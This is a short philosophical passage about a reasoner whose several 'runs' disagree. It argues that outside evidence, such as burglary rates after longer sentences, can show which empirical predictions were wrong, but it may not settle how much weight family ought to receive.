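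She needs information from outside the runs to find out which ones went wrong. If ten districts lengthen their sentences and burglary falls in none of them, she has good reason to think that the runs that predicted a fall were mistaken, whichever argument they began with. She couldn't learn from such evidence whether an Ana who scores 70 because she puts her family first is more mistaken than one who scores 40. Unless all fully rational people would agree about how much relatives should count, it may be that neither Ana is more mistaken than the other.
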